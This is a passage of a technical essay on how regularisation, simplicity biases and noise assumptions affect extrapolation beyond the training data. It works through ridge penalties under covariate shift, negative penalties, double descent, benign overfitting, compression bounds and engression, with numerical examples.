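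Cross-validation tunes $\lambda$ to the training population, so here more training data would bring its choice closer to 47.7, which is the wrong value after the shift. Even without a shift, cross-validation can be inaccurate if the cases are correlated, as successive measurements in time usually are. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (2024) reports that, on such data, only a version corrected for the correlations recovered the exact error.

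*TRACE* (2026), a study of how to attribute changes in error under covariate shift, shows that a penalty can make fitted coefficients differ between populations that share the same true coefficients. With unlimited data from a source population whose inputs have mean zero and variance 1, a ridge penalty multiplies every coefficient by $1/(1+\lambda)$. If an input has mean $m$ in the target population, its mean square rises to $1 + m^2$, and training there would multiply its coefficient by $(1+m^2)/(1+m^2+\lambda)$. For $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 3$, the two factors are 0.50 and 0.91, whereas both would be 1 without the penalty.

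### When the best penalty is zero or negative

In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) give a general theory for models whose number of inputs $p$ is comparable to, or larger than, the number of training cases $n$. They write $\varphi$ for $p/n$ and average the training loss over cases, so their $\lambda$ is the one above divided by $n$. They also allow $\lambda$ to be negative, which favours large coefficients and so pushes the estimates away from zero.

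This can make sense because a model with more inputs than cases shrinks its coefficients even without a penalty. Many sets of coefficients then fit the training data perfectly, and the unpenalised method in their paper picks the smallest. Patil and colleagues express the total shrinkage as an effective penalty $\mu$, which solves

$$\mu = \lambda + \varphi\cdot\text{average of }\frac{\mu r}{r+\mu},$$

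where the average is over the variances $r$ of the training inputs along their principal directions. If all these variances are 1 and $\lambda = 0$, the solution for $\varphi > 1$ is $\mu = \varphi - 1$. With 150 inputs and 100 cases, $\mu$ is 0.5 and the fit recovers on average only $1/(1+\mu)$, or two thirds, of each coefficient. A negative $\lambda$ cancels some of this bias at the cost of more variance.

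Their error formula has the usual noise, bias and variance terms, plus terms for any change in the true coefficients between training and test. The table gives the best penalty in the main cases they study.

| Situation | Best penalty |
|---|---|
| Inputs shift; true coefficients are random with mean zero and equal variance | Positive, and the same for every target population |
| Inputs shift; fewer inputs than cases | Zero or positive |
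| Inputs shift; more inputs than cases; target inputs uncorrelated with equal variance | Zero or positive |
| Inputs shift; more inputs than cases; training inputs uncorrelated with equal variance; target varies most where effects are strong | Negative if the noise is low enough |
| Coefficients change so that effects are stronger in the target; very little noise | Can be negative, even with fewer inputs than cases |

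In the first row, the best value is $\varphi$ divided by the signal-to-noise ratio. After allowing for the factor of $n$, this equals the noise variance divided by the prior variance, as in the Bayesian reading of ridge regression. The prior behind the penalty is true here, so an analyst who uses it doesn't need to retune the penalty for a new population. The formula for $\lambda^*$ gives the same result, since the weights cancel if all the squared coefficients are equal on average. Patil and colleagues warn that such evenly spread coefficients are generally unrealistic.

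For the fourth row, let $\beta$ be the true coefficients, $\Sigma_0$ the covariance of the inputs in the target population, and $\bar v$ their average variance there. The condition for a negative penalty works out as

$$\beta^\top\Sigma_0\beta > \bar v\left(\|\beta\|^2 + \Big(\frac{\varphi}{\varphi-1}\Big)^3\sigma^2\right).$$

The left side is the variance of the true signal in the target population. The first term on the right is what that variance would be if the inputs varied equally in all directions. So inputs in the target population have to vary more than average in the directions that affect the signal, by a margin that grows with the noise. In one illustration, $\varphi = 1.5$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, which makes the left side 0.83 and the right side 0.77.

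In that case the best penalty is negative, but the formula gives an error less than 0.1% below that of no penalty, and about 2% below that of the penalty tuned to the training population. A negative best penalty does not by itself imply a large gain. The earlier 20-input example never needed a negative penalty, yet using the wrong positive one tripled the error.

The simplest example of the last row has a single slope and no noise. If the sum of the squared inputs is $S$, ridge multiplies the least-squares slope by $S/(S+\lambda)$. If the true slope in the target population is twice as large as in training, then $\lambda = -S/2$ gives exactly the right slope. But no one could infer that value from the training data alone. Someone who knows that effects will be stronger in the target population could build that knowledge in more directly by choosing a larger shrinkage target.

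Patil and colleagues also tried ridge regression on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained the model to predict each digit's numerical value from 1,000 random features of its image, using only 64 images at a time. They then removed more and more digits from the test set.

| Digits missing from the test set | Best penalty |
|---|---|
| None | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.48 |
| 3, 4 | 0.00 |
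| 2, 3, 4 | −0.48 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.44 |

As the shift grows, the best penalty falls steadily, becoming negative, and then jumps to its highest value, so a larger shift does not reliably call for a weaker penalty. One proposed explanation is that removing the 1s left digits that were less well aligned with the directions that matter. This is plausible, but it was offered after the result was known. The experiment also only removes familiar digits from the test set, so it provides little evidence about inputs unlike anything in training.

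More encouragingly, one of their theorems shows that if someone tunes the penalty to the target population, the error never rises as the number of training cases per input grows, whatever the shift. With a fixed penalty, it can rise. But the theorem assumes the best possible $\lambda$, and the paper does not offer a way to find it from the training data.

### Later work on ridge penalties

*Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) gives conditions under which a shift in the inputs does limited harm. It bounds the bias and variance of ridge regression by their values without the shift, multiplied by factors that measure how far the inputs have moved. If those factors stay below some constant, the error falls with more data at the same rate as it would without the shift. The constant can still be large, and it grows as inputs move further from the training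 range.

Other recent papers study negative penalties without any shift. In *A Ridge Too Far*, Kim and Oh (2025) look at small datasets in which the useful signal lies along directions where the inputs vary little. Ordinary ridge regression shrinks those directions most, so it removes signal the model needs. They show that moving the penalty in the negative direction helps when it removes more bias than it adds variance. They compare against a baseline that already shrinks the coefficients. For models with more inputs than cases, Patil and colleagues found almost the opposite condition, in which a negative penalty tends to help when the signal lies along directions where the inputs vary a lot. The choice of sign for the penalty therefore depends on the type of problem as well as on where the signal lies.

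Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints*, points out that negative penalties are limited because they correct most along low-variance directions, where the estimates are noisiest. A penalty of $-\nu$ multiplies the unpenalised coefficient along a direction with variance $r$ by $r/(r-\nu)$, and it only works if $\nu$ is smaller than every non-zero $r$. With $\nu = 0.5$, the coefficient grows by 5% along a direction with $r = 10$ but doubles along one with $r = 1$.

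Zhao instead fits the coefficients step by step, running gradient descent on the objective with the negative penalty and stopping early. This can enlarge the strong directions while the weak ones stay small. In an idealised model where the weak directions have $\rho$ times the variance of the strong ones, the error is of order $\rho$, compared with at least order $\sqrt\rho$ for any workable negative penalty without early stopping. If $\rho$ is 0.01, these orders are 0.01 and 0.1, up to constant factors. Zhao chooses the penalty and stopping time using held-out data from the training population, so the method would have the same problem as ordinary cross-validation after a shift.

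### The bias that nobody can measure

Variance is easier to estimate than bias outside the range of the data. In the polynomial example, the variances at $x = 3$ depended only on the training inputs, the form of the model and the noise level, so the analyst could have calculated them before taking any measurements. For more complicated models, the analyst can estimate the variance by refitting on resampled data. The bias at $x = 3$ is $g(3) - \bar f(3)$, which the analyst can't calculate in the same way because nobody has measured $g(3)$.

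Agreement among models fitted to different samples is evidence of low variance, but not of low bias. For example, a method that always predicts zero gives the same predictions for every sample, even where the true value is far from zero.

The decomposition also gives the size of a bias but no basis for choosing one bias over another. Suppose that, in the polynomial example, the analyst fixes the weight on $p_3$ in advance and estimates only the intercept and slope. Whatever weight the analyst picks, the model has two free constants and a variance of $2.1\sigma^2$ at $x = 3$. The true weight is $2\sigma$, and the errors are in multiples of $\sigma^2$.

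| Weight fixed in advance | Average error at training inputs | Error at $x = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1.8\sigma$ | 0.18 | 27 |
| 0 (the straight line) | 0.33 | 2,475 |
| $-2\sigma$ | 0.76 | 9,894 |

A weight of $1.8\sigma$ is slightly wrong, so the first model is biased, yet its error at $x = 3$ is 60 times smaller than that of the unbiased cubic. Fixing the weight anywhere within about $1.6\sigma$ of its true value gives better predictions there than estimating it from the data. The three models in the table are equally complex by the usual measures. To choose among them, the analyst needs a reason to expect a particular cubic term, such as an earlier experiment over a wider range or a physical law that predicts its size.

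## Do large networks that fit their training data perfectly change the account?

Many large neural networks fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well, although the classical complexity curve implies that models this flexible should have a large variance and predict badly. This undermines the idea that good prediction needs few parameters or an explicit penalty. It has much less bearing on extrapolation, because nearly all the evidence concerns test cases from the same distribution as the training data.

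### Networks that can memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the training labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with random ones. Standard image networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, with no change to their settings. Their accuracy on test pictures was about 10%, the same as guessing. These networks could therefore have memorised the true labels too, without learning anything general, so limited capacity cannot explain why they usually predict well.

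They also trained networks on the true labels with and without each of two regularisers, weight decay and random cropping. Weight decay is a ridge-style penalty on the squared weights. Random cropping is a form of data augmentation that trains the network on shifted cut-outs of each picture. Every network in the table fitted its training data perfectly.

| Network | Parameters | Random cropping | Weight decay | Test accuracy |
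|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 1.65 million | Yes | Yes | 89.1% |
| Convolutional | 1.65 million | Yes | No | 89.3% |
| Convolutional | 1.65 million | No | Yes | 86.0% |
| Convolutional | 1.65 million | No | No | 85.8% |
| Fully connected | 1.74 million | No | Yes | 53.4% |
| Fully connected | 1.74 million | No | No | 52.4% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good predictions. This is fair for weight decay, which changed accuracy by less than one point. Random cropping, which encodes the knowledge that a shifted picture shows the same object, added about three points. The convolutional architecture added more than 30 points, with slightly fewer parameters. These few comparisons can't establish a rule, but they fit the view that a regulariser's value depends on how much knowledge of the problem it encodes.

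### Double descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) studied models as their complexity increased past the point of fitting the training data perfectly. They trained a model on 10,000 handwritten digits using random features, which are fixed random functions of each image, and fitted only the weights on those features. When many sets of weights fitted the data perfectly, they chose the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

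As the number of features grew, the test error first fell and then rose to a peak at 10,000, just enough for the model to fit every training case. With more features, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent. The best model was the limit with infinitely many features.

Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to smaller weights. At the peak, essentially only one fit is perfect, and it usually needs very large weights. Adding features allows other perfect fits, which can have smaller weights. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, going from 40 features to 4,000 cut the scaled size of the weights from 695 to 159, and the curve became visibly smoother.

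They found the same pattern in random forests and small neural networks. In the networks, the peak came where the number of parameters equalled the number of cases times the number of classes. By that rule, a network would need about a billion parameters to fit ImageNet perfectly. Many ImageNet networks of the time were smaller than that, so the classical curve still applied to them.

Double descent was observed before it was named, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites related work going back to 1989. In *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), Curth and colleagues question whether it contradicts the classical curve. They argue that for several of these methods, the error follows the usual U-shape when complexity is measured by the effective number of parameters. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn note that this argument does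 not address deep learning.

### How a perfect fit to noise can be harmless

Benign overfitting means fitting noise exactly without losing much accuracy. The term comes from 2020 work on linear regression by Bartlett and colleagues. In a later review, they split the fitted function into a simple part that is useful for prediction and a "spiky" part that passes through the noise.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a regression has a few useful inputs, forming the matrix $X$, and $p$ useless ones that are independent with variance $s^2$. There are $n$ training cases, far fewer than $p$. Among all the coefficients that fit the outputs exactly, take the smallest set. The useless inputs of different cases are nearly orthogonal, and those of each case have a squared length of about $ps^2$. The coefficients on the useful inputs then come out as approximately

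$$\hat\beta = (X^\top X + ps^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

This is ridge regression with $\lambda = ps^2$, although nobody added a penalty. The useless inputs fit the training residuals that the ridge fit leaves. In a new case from the same population, their contribution to the prediction has a variance of about $n/p$ times the mean squared residual of the ridge fit. With 100 cases, 10,000 useless inputs and a mean squared residual of 1, that variance is about 0.01.

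The overfitting is benign only while the useless inputs stay small. If their standard deviation is ten times larger in a new population, the same contribution has a variance of 1, as large as that of the residuals, and no check on the training data would have revealed this beforehand.

The implicit penalty can also be too strong, so that a model that fits the training data badly predicts better than one that fits it perfectly. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, study a simplified problem with one useful input, whose variance is $\gamma$, and $d$ useless inputs with variance 1. With a single training case, the fitted coefficients are a multiple of that case's inputs. For $\gamma = 100$ and $d = 1{,}000$, their formulas give a test error of 0.83 for the multiple that fits the case exactly, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The best multiple is ten times larger and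 reduces the test error to 0.09, although its squared error on the training case is 81. A ridge penalty of −990 would give the same coefficients, which makes this an extreme case of the negative penalties that Patil and colleagues studied.

### A penalty centred on the wrong answer

Several years before these papers, Grosse's *Prior knowledge and overfitting* (2013) described a simulated linear regression with 100 inputs, fitted by least squares, taking the smallest coefficients when several sets fitted perfectly. The test error rose as the number of training examples approached 100, then fell. This is double descent with the number of inputs fixed and the number of examples varying.

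The peak comes from variance. By a standard result for independent Gaussian inputs with variance 1 and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the predictions is $\sigma^2 n/(99-n)$ when $n$ is below 99 and $100\sigma^2/(n-101)$ when $n$ is above 101.

| Training examples | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, in multiples of $\sigma^2$ | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 |

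An ordinary L2 penalty removed the peak. To test whether it helped because zero is a reasonable guess for the coefficients, Grosse centred the penalty on $-w$, the opposite of the true coefficients $w$. With few examples, this did worse than no penalty. But it still removed the peak, and from there on it outperformed the unpenalised fit. He concluded that in linear regression the penalty encodes knowledge about how the algorithm goes wrong, not about where good solutions lie.

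The ridge formulas for bias and variance explain the result. Along a principal direction where the training inputs have sum of squares $d_j$, moving the target from zero to $\mu_j$ changes the squared bias to $\lambda^2(\theta_j-\mu_j)^2/(d_j+\lambda)^2$, where $\theta_j$ is the true coefficient, but doesn't change the variance. The penalty caps the variance at $\sigma^2/(4\lambda)$. Without a penalty, the variance is $\sigma^2/d_j$, which is very large when $d_j$ is close to zero. With about as many examples as inputs, at least one direction usually has a tiny $d_j$, so the cap is useful even when the target is absurd.

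For extrapolation, though, the target matters a great deal. The table shows the squared error of a coefficient whose true value is 1, with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$. The inputs vary widely along one direction ($d_j = 1{,}000$) and very little along the other ($d_j = 0.1$).

| Penalty | Well-covered direction | Poorly covered direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0010 | 10 |
| Target −1 (the opposite of the truth) | 0.0014 | 3.9 |
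| Target 0 | 0.0011 | 0.98 |
| Target 1 (the truth) | 0.0010 | 0.001 |

In the poorly covered direction, a penalty that pulls towards zero, the wrong target, still gives a smaller error than no penalty, which is Grosse's effect. But pulling towards the right target makes the error about a thousand times smaller than pulling towards zero does. If a new population varies mostly along that direction, this difference will largely determine how accurate the predictions for it are.

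Replacing a penalty's target with a wrong one should therefore do little harm if the penalty only stabilises the fit. If the penalty supplies knowledge, the wrong target should remove the benefit, and the loss should be greatest where the training data are sparse. Grosse's conclusion is right about the peak but too general for extrapolation.

Reducing instability can still help in new conditions. Grosse's example is dropout, which randomly switches off half of a network's units at each training step. This discourages pairs of units with large opposing weights, whose contributions mostly cancel in training but may stop cancelling if the data shift slightly.

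### Wilson's soft preference for simplicity

Wilson argues that benign overfitting and double descent are neither mysterious nor peculiar to neural networks. He recommends keeping the set of possible functions as flexible as possible and adding a soft preference for simple ones, rather than restricting the set. Explicit penalties can supply this preference, but so can the architecture, the training algorithm or the model's size.

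His main illustration is a polynomial whose penalty $\gamma^j w_j^2$ rises with the power $j$. A 150th-order version described both simple and complex data reasonably well, but it could also fit pure noise perfectly. He also compared a penalised 15th-order polynomial with unpenalised polynomials of order 2 and 15. On three problems of varying complexity, the penalised one did at least as well as both at every sample size.

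This is good evidence for soft preferences inside the range of the data, but it doesn't automatically carry over to extrapolation. Wilson writes that if the data lie on a straight line, the line will have the lowest penalty and the model will choose it, but this is only approximately true. For example, when a cubic polynomial is fitted to the points $(-1,-1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ with $\gamma = 2$, the line $y = x$ has a penalty of 2, while the curve $0.8x + 0.2x^3$ also passes through all three points and has a penalty of only 1.6. The two never differ by more than 0.08 between −1 and 1, but at $x = 3$ the line predicts 3 and the curve predicts 7.8.

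This penalty also applies to the slope of the line, so moving some of the slope into the cubic term reduces the penalty slightly. Leaving $a + bx$ unpenalised, as the smoothing spline does, would give the line zero penalty and recover it exactly. A fourth data point on the line would also help, because no other cubic would pass through all four points. With a 150th-order polynomial, however, many other curves usually fit the data perfectly.

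### A guarantee for models with short descriptions

Wilson supports his recipe with a theorem, the countable-hypothesis bound. A hypothesis $h$ is one particular fitted function from a countable collection. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis in the collection satisfies

$$R(h) - \hat R(h) \le \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(1/(\delta P(h))\big)}{2n}}.$$

- $R(h)$ is the expected loss on new cases, and $\hat R(h)$ is the average loss on the $n$ training cases.
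- $\Delta$ is the width of the range of possible losses, which is 1 if the loss counts errors as 0 or 1.
- $P(h)$ is the prior weight of the hypothesis, which has to be fixed before anyone sees the data.
- $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails.

The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality. For a fixed $h$, it limits the probability that $R(h)$ exceeds $\hat R(h)$ by more than $t$ to $\exp(-2nt^2/\Delta^2)$. Setting this limit equal to $\delta P(h)$ and solving for $t$ gives the square-root term. The probability that the bound fails for at least one $h$ in the collection is then at most the sum of the $\delta P(h)$, which is at most $\delta$.

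Wilson chooses a prior that halves the weight for every extra bit in a function's shortest description. The penalty then depends on how compressible the trained model is, not on how many functions the architecture could represent. Suppose a network is trained on 50,000 images and $\delta$ is 0.05. If its 1.65 million parameters take 32 bits each, the square-root term is about 19, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the trained network compresses to 10,000 bits, the term falls to about 0.26. More refined versions give tighter bounds, and Wilson cites one that guarantees, with 95% probability, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

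The bound gives no guarantee for extrapolation. Hoeffding's inequality describes how an average varies around its expected value, so $R(h)$ is the expected loss on the distribution that produced the training data. If the relationship between inputs and outputs stays the same and no input is more than $W$ times as common in a new population as in the training distribution, the expected loss there is at most $W R(h)$. No finite $W$ exists if the new population includes inputs that never occur in the training distribution. The sine curve and its Taylor polynomial both have short formulas, so the bound is about the same for both and gives no reason to prefer either continuation.

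### Is simplicity doing the work?

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that appeals to "simplicity" rest on an unstated assumption. In classical learning theory, limiting the class of functions provably keeps training and test error close together, whether or not each function in the class is simple. The newer explanations concern the simplicity of a single function, which depends on the language used to describe it. The sine has a short description in a language with a symbol for sine, but the polynomial is easier to describe in a language with only addition and multiplication.

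They add that compression bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which depends on the problem. Wilson notes that the bound holds for any prior, so a prior that favoured bizarre functions would be equally valid. His theorem can certify a particular network after training, but it can't explain why real data have short descriptions. The choice of description language matters even more for extrapolation, because the data can't correct a bad one.

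Experiments also suggest that the preference for simplicity should depend on the problem. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that networks with a stronger simplicity bias did significantly better on simple targets, but their advantage shrank on complex ones. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let an algorithm redesign the activation function, the nonlinear function inside each unit of a network. The redesigned functions barely improved on the standard choice for image classification. On 16 datasets in table form, where ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, the redesigned functions closed the gap. Teney and colleagues link these gains to the networks learning more complex functions from the data.

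### When the simplest fit extrapolates correctly

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, state conditions under which a preference for simplicity provably works outside the training distribution. In one of their experiments, an image generator trained on pictures of circles with four of the eight combinations of background, colour and size produced correct pictures of the other four. A small network trained to return its input near four corners of a cube also extrapolated to the other four corners. Networks trained to give wrong answers at those corners had larger weights. However, most of the wrong answers were arbitrary shifts or swaps, which almost any sensible measure would rank as more complex than returning the input.

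Their theory assumes that the relationship between inputs and outputs does not change and that the model family contains the truth. Many parameter settings may fit the training population equally well. The key assumption is that the true setting $\beta^*$ has the smallest value of a simplicity measure $R(\beta)$ among them, such as the sum of squared parameters. (This $R$ is a penalty, unlike the expected loss above.)

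In the first theorem, every other perfect fit exceeds the true model's $R$ by at least a fixed gap $\Delta$, and the training loss curves upward in every direction around each perfect fit. With a suitable penalty strength and enough data, the excess error in the new population is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$\frac{\log n}{n}\left[\operatorname{Tr}(I_T I_S^{-1}) + \frac{B_0^2\,\|I_T^{1/2}I_S^{-1}\nabla R(\beta^*)\|^2}{\Delta^2}\right].$$

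The matrices $I_S$ and $I_T$ measure how sharply the loss rises around the truth in the training and new populations, and $B_0$ reflects how much the training loss fluctuates between samples. The first term is large if the new population depends on parameters that the training data barely determine. The second term comes from the penalty and grows as the gap narrows. The recommended penalty strength depends on $\Delta$, which an analyst would rarely know.

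For example, if a wave $\sin(\omega x)$ is measured only at whole numbers, frequencies of 1 and $1 + 2\pi$ give identical values, so no amount of such data can separate them. A penalty on $\omega^2$ selects the slower wave. Its predictions between whole numbers are right if the true wave is the slower one and wrong if it is the faster one, however much data there are. The theorem assumes that the truth is simple, like the slower wave here, and gives a rate of learning under that assumption, but it does not justify the assumption.

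The second theorem allows a continuous range of perfect fits, but it requires any perfect fit whose $R$ exceeds the true value by a small $\Delta$ to lie within a distance $\Delta^\tau$ of the truth, with $\tau$ at least 9. This seems impossible in the setting the theorem is meant for. Very close to the truth, $R$ would have to increase at least as fast as the ninth root of the distance. But the theorem also requires $R$ to be smooth, and a smooth $R$ can increase at most in proportion to the distance, which is far slower. The second theorem therefore appears to add little to the first.

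### When a penalty suppresses shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts well in the training population but fails elsewhere. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse how a penalty can steer a model away from shortcuts. They write the prediction as $g + h$, where $g$ is a structured part that transfers to new conditions and $h$ is a shortcut part that does not. The model repeats its internal computation $k$ times before answering.

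They assume that structured functions have similar errors in both populations, that shortcuts cannot repair what the structured part misses in the new one, and that the penalty limits the shortcut part while affecting the structured part only mildly. Then

$$L_{\text{train}} \le \delta_k, \qquad C_1\varepsilon_k \le L_{\text{new}} \le C_2(\varepsilon_k + \rho_k).$$

Here $L_{\text{train}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$ are the expected errors in the two populations. $\delta_k$ is the lowest penalised training error from shortcuts alone, $\varepsilon_k$ is the lowest training error from the structured part alone, and $\rho_k$ is an upper bound on the penalty for that structured fit. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ don't depend on these errors.

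In their worked example, the output is twice one of eight inputs, each equal to 1 or −1. Another input is always 1 in training and −1 in the new population. The shortcut part can memorise all 128 training patterns. The structured part multiplies each input $k$ times by a number no larger than 1.1.

| Repetitions | Largest structured coefficient | Training error | Error in new population |
|---|---|---|---|
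| $k = 1$ | 1.10 | At most 0.006 | At least 0.81 |
| $k = 8$ | 2.14 | At most 0.006 | At most 0.056 |

With one repetition, the structured part cannot reach the true coefficient of 2, so the model memorises the rest. With eight, it can reach 2 at a penalty of about 0.00001, whereas memorisation alone would incur a penalty of about 0.005. The penalty strength is the same in both rows, but it helps only once the correct explanation is available and incurs a smaller penalty than memorisation. This change is not visible in the training error.

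Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern in a looped transformer, a network that applies the same block repeatedly. Its task was to follow four jumps through a sequence, and in training the positions it visited always added up to an even number. Accuracy on such cases was close to 100% with about two loops, but accuracy on sequences with an odd total kept improving up to about 44 loops. Similarly, a small language model trained on polynomial equations showed no clear gain on those equations when allowed more than 256 tokens of reasoning, but its accuracy on mixed arithmetic kept rising up to the largest limit, 4,096 tokens.

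These experiments don't directly show that a penalty was responsible. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that some natural-looking shortcuts may remain because the regulariser does not discourage them strongly enough.

### What should replace the parameter count?

Parameter counts are as misleading for these networks as they are for penalised splines. Two of Zhang and colleagues' networks had almost the same number and fitted the training data equally well, but differed by over 30 points in test accuracy. Wilson discusses two replacements. One is compressibility, as in the countable-hypothesis bound. The other is effective dimensionality,

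$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i\frac{h_i}{h_i+\alpha},$$

where the $h_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and $\alpha$ is a regularisation constant. A large $h_i$ means that the data determine the corresponding combination of parameters well. If two eigenvalues are 1,000 and 100, another thousand are 0.001 and $\alpha$ is 1, the effective dimensionality is about 3, although the model has 1,002 parameters. For ridge regression, the same formula gives the effective degrees of freedom.

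Wilson reports that effective dimensionality closely follows the second descent of the test error, and cites evidence that larger networks can end training with fewer effective parameters than smaller ones. He suggests that as networks grow, simple solutions fill a larger share of parameter space, which makes them easier to find. He also warns that the measure depends on the parameterisation, and that a low value does not guarantee good predictions.

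Both replacements are better than a parameter count for predictions within the training population, but neither measures how well a model will extrapolate. For example, the slope $r$ in $f(x) + r\max(0, x-b)$ affects only predictions beyond the data, so it has an eigenvalue of zero and adds nothing to the effective dimensionality.

The trace $\operatorname{Tr}(I_T I_S^{-1})$ in Ge and colleagues' bound is more informative because it compares the two populations. Without a shift, it equals the number of parameters. For the polynomials fitted to 11 points between −1 and 1, predicting at $x = 3$ raises the trace from 2 to about 23 for the line and from 4 to about 17,800 for the cubic. But the trace still measures only variance. In the example where the true function had a small cubic term, the line had a far smaller trace than the cubic but a larger error at $x = 3$.

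## Which assumptions make extrapolation provably possible?

Any proof that a method extrapolates correctly has to assume something about what happens beyond the data. One way to compare such assumptions is by how much disagreement they allow there. In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) take two functions that agree everywhere in the training range and ask how far apart they can be at a distance $\delta$ beyond it. For straight lines the largest possible gap is zero. For functions whose slope never exceeds $L$ in size it is $2L\delta$, because one function can rise at slope $L$ from the edge while the other falls at the same rate. For increasing functions the gap has no limit, because their slope has no upper bound.

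Knowing only that a response increases with the input is nearly useless for extrapolation. Shen and Meinshausen prove that this knowledge becomes useful when combined with an assumption about where the noise enters.

### Noise that enters before the curve

Ordinary regression assumes $Y = g(X) + \eta$, where the noise $\eta$ moves each response up or down. Shen and Meinshausen instead consider

$$Y = g(X + \eta),$$

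which they call pre-additive noise. The noise moves the input sideways and the curve $g$ then acts on the result. This might happen if the dose that reaches a patient's blood differs from the prescribed one. A measurement at the edge of the training range then sometimes reflects the curve beyond the edge.

Suppose the true curve is $g(u) = u^2$, the inputs run from 2 to 4, and the noise is uniform between −1 and 1. The analyst has plenty of data and knows only that $g$ is increasing and that the noise has median zero and the same distribution at every input.

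1. Because $g$ is increasing, the median response at $x$ is $g(x)$, and the 90th percentile is $g(x+q)$, where $q$ is the 90th percentile of the noise.
2. At $x = 3$ the median is 9 and the 90th percentile is 14.44. The median reaches 14.44 at $x = 3.8$, so $q$ must be 0.8.
3. At $x = 4$, the last input, the 90th percentile is 23.04. This must be $g(4.8)$, although nobody has taken a measurement at 4.8.

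Higher percentiles extend the curve as far as $x = 5$, where the noise runs out.

Engression, the method in the paper, does all this in one fit. It trains a neural network $g(x, \varepsilon)$ that takes random noise $\varepsilon$ as an extra input, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[|Y - g(X,\varepsilon)| - \tfrac12\,|g(X,\varepsilon) - g(X,\varepsilon')|\Big],$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is a second, independent draw. The first term keeps the simulated responses close to the real ones, and the second rewards spread. If the model can represent the true distribution of responses at each input, the minimum is at that distribution.

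The guarantee assumes a strictly increasing or decreasing, nonlinear $g$, symmetric noise of at most $\eta_{\max}$, and unlimited data up to $x_{\max}$. Engression then recovers $g$ exactly up to $x_{\max} + \eta_{\max}$. More noise therefore extends the range, which is the opposite of its usual effect. With a finite sample the range is shorter, since it depends on the rarest responses. Least squares does not benefit from the same assumption because it fits only the average response, not the spread. Penalties on the fitted curve, like those in the earlier sections, cannot encode this prior knowledge because it concerns the noise.

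In an extreme case, the data cover only two inputs and $g$ is a quadratic with three unknown constants. Infinitely many quadratics match the average outputs at those two inputs, so the least-squares error elsewhere can be arbitrarily large. Engression recovers all three constants, with an error that shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

This guarantee no longer holds if the noise is vertical (added to the output) rather than sideways (added to the input). Take $Y = x + x^2 + \eta$, measured at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$. The spread is the same at both inputs, which is what a straight line would produce with sideways noise. Engression therefore converges to the line $4x - 2$ through the two averages and predicts 18 at $x = 5$, where the true value is 30. Although the line is the wrong curve, Shen and Meinshausen call it a useful fallback, and it is certainly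 better than an arbitrary quadratic.

They also compared methods on 590 splits of real data, each training on one side of a cut-off and testing on the other. Engression's squared error was more than 10% above the best method's in 28% of the splits. The figure was 56% for similar networks trained by least squares, 54% for linear regression and 83% for a random-forest method. They used nearly every pair of variables in both directions, predicting each variable from the other. The noise assumption cannot hold exactly in both directions, so the results partly test how well engression works when that assumption is not exactly true.

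### From single factors to combinations

Laboratories often vary one factor at a time, for instance by testing each drug alone, and then want to know what two drugs do together. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) uses pre-additive noise to predict the effects of untested combinations.

Suppose a response has a median of 1 and a 90th percentile of 2 without drugs. Drug A alone raises these to 2 and 4, and so does drug B. An additive model, in which each drug adds its own effect, predicts a median of 3 for both together. Now suppose that $Y = g(x_A + x_B + \text{noise})$ with $g$ increasing. Without drugs, going from median noise to 90th-percentile noise raises the response from 1 to 2. At median noise, drug A also raises the response from 1 to 2, so it is equivalent to that much extra noise. Giving both drugs at median noise therefore produces the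 same response as giving B alone at 90th-percentile noise, so the median response to both drugs is 4.

If each drug had only moved the whole distribution up by 1, the 90th percentile for B alone would have been 3, and the same argument would have given 3. The change in spread is the evidence for an interaction.

The full model, called DExtrI, is

$$Y = \sum_j f_j(X_j) + \sum_k g_k\big(\beta_k^\top X + h_k(\varepsilon)\big).$$

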